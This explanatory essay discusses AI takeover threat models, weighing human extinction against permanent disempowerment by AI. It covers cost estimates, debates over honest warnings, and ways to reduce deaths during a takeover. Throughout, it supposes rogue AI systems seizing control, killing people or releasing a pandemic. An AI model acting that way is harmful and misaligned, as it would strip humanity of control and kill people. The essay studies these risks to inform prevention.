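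Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about deaths should change few decisions, because any survivors would be disempowered and the future would be much worse anyway. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano likewise calls the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation. Soares mostly cares about making the universe wonderful, and thinks it matters little by comparison whether people end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid.

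A rough calculation supports their view of how much effort to spend. The podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* notes that US agencies pay up to $4 million to save one citizen, which makes the death of all Americans a $1,300 trillion disaster. At that price, cutting the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth $3.3 trillion if takeovers kill 25% of people and $11.7 trillion if they kill 90%. Either figure would justify an enormous effort, even if we place no value on distant galaxies.

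But some decisions do depend on the difference between extinction and subordination. Truthdig reports that when Yudkowsky was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence, he answered that enough should survive to form a viable population with a food supply, so that humanity could still reach the stars. Yudkowsky expects the technology to kill everyone, and if he is right, a disaster that left some survivors would be better by every standard. Someone who expected comfortable subordination and cared only about people now alive should refuse to let anyone die to prevent it.

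The speed of AI development is a less extreme case. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that building AI within 10 years and getting a tiny part of the universe makes little sense if people could get far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years. Waiting that long would lose around 730 of the four billion galaxies, while subordination would lose all but four. But everyone alive today would die before the wait ended, and AI might have extended their lives. Nesov doubts that many people really put the living first, since so few arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival. A commenter gives a good alternative explanation. People may doubt that a frozen brain can be revived as the same person, or that anyone would keep it frozen through a period of upheaval.

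Yudkowsky and Soares see no fundamental tension between protecting people now alive and improving the long-term future, because not building superintelligence for the foreseeable future would do both. They are right if a takeover would probably kill everyone. They are less clearly right about somebody who is old or seriously ill and expects AI rulers to be kind.

### How to warn people honestly

One commenter on Soares's essay worries that, if Soares cares most about the long future, saying that everyone will die could be a convenient way to recruit people who care about something else. The commenter argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe. If the claim of near-certain death is false, it could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise rank lower. The commenter compares this to climate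 activists who falsely say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everybody.

Soares denies misleading anyone. The essay was about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and Soares expects something that most people would call death. Soares agrees that it would be wrong to use "humanity will die" to mean that people will be confined to the solar system. Soares also suspects that people who say they care mainly about their own circle would change their minds on reflection, but both this and much of the opposing view are guesses. Researchers had done relatively little work on how people value different possible futures when the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* appeared in 2019.

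Christiano objects partly on practical grounds. He says that arguing a takeover is 100% rather than 50% likely to kill people adds little to the case against it and makes those who give the warning look unreasonable. In reply, Soares was somewhat persuaded that it could mislead people to leave out the possibility that an AI might store their minds and run them later, and he considered adding footnotes about this.

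Whether a warning is honest depends on what the speaker believes. Soares can sincerely say "everyone will die," but Greenblatt would have to say that AI might take permanent control and that perhaps half of humanity would die. Speaking only of "disempowerment" would also mislead, because few listeners would guess that the word might include four billion deaths.

### Changing the outcome without preventing a takeover

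Developers could try to make extinction less likely, even if people still lost control, by giving AI systems some lasting regard for existing people and what they want. If the causes of extinction are independent, Greenblatt's inputs imply a 22% chance of extinction after a takeover. Raising the chance that AIs have a motive to spare people from 85% to 99% would cut that to 10%. If a takeover is 40% likely and about a third of people die even when humanity survives, this would save about 250 million lives on average. Reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save about 40 million.

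The ranking reverses if value grows in proportion to resources. The percentage point is then worth about 200 million times as much as the regard, because it improves people's chance of keeping all the resources, while the regard helps them keep only a billionth of them. Greenblatt may be right that both kinds of people should worry about a takeover, but they should not always fund the same project.

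An AI that cared about humans in a distorted way might keep them alive in conditions they hated, whereas an indifferent one would have killed them. Developers would therefore need to aim for AI that respects what people want, and test whether it still does so when this interferes with a task. A commenter on Nesov's essay thinks that if AIs valued people only a little more than is needed to keep them alive, the AIs might share real power with them.

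Greenblatt notes that other measures could reduce deaths during the takeover itself and during failed attempts. If one of many rogue AIs released a pandemic, better disease detection, stores of protective equipment and communities that can isolate themselves would save lives even if another AI later took control. Developers could also train AI systems never to carry out threats to hurt people. This would do little to prevent extinction but would make some fates worse than extinction less likely.
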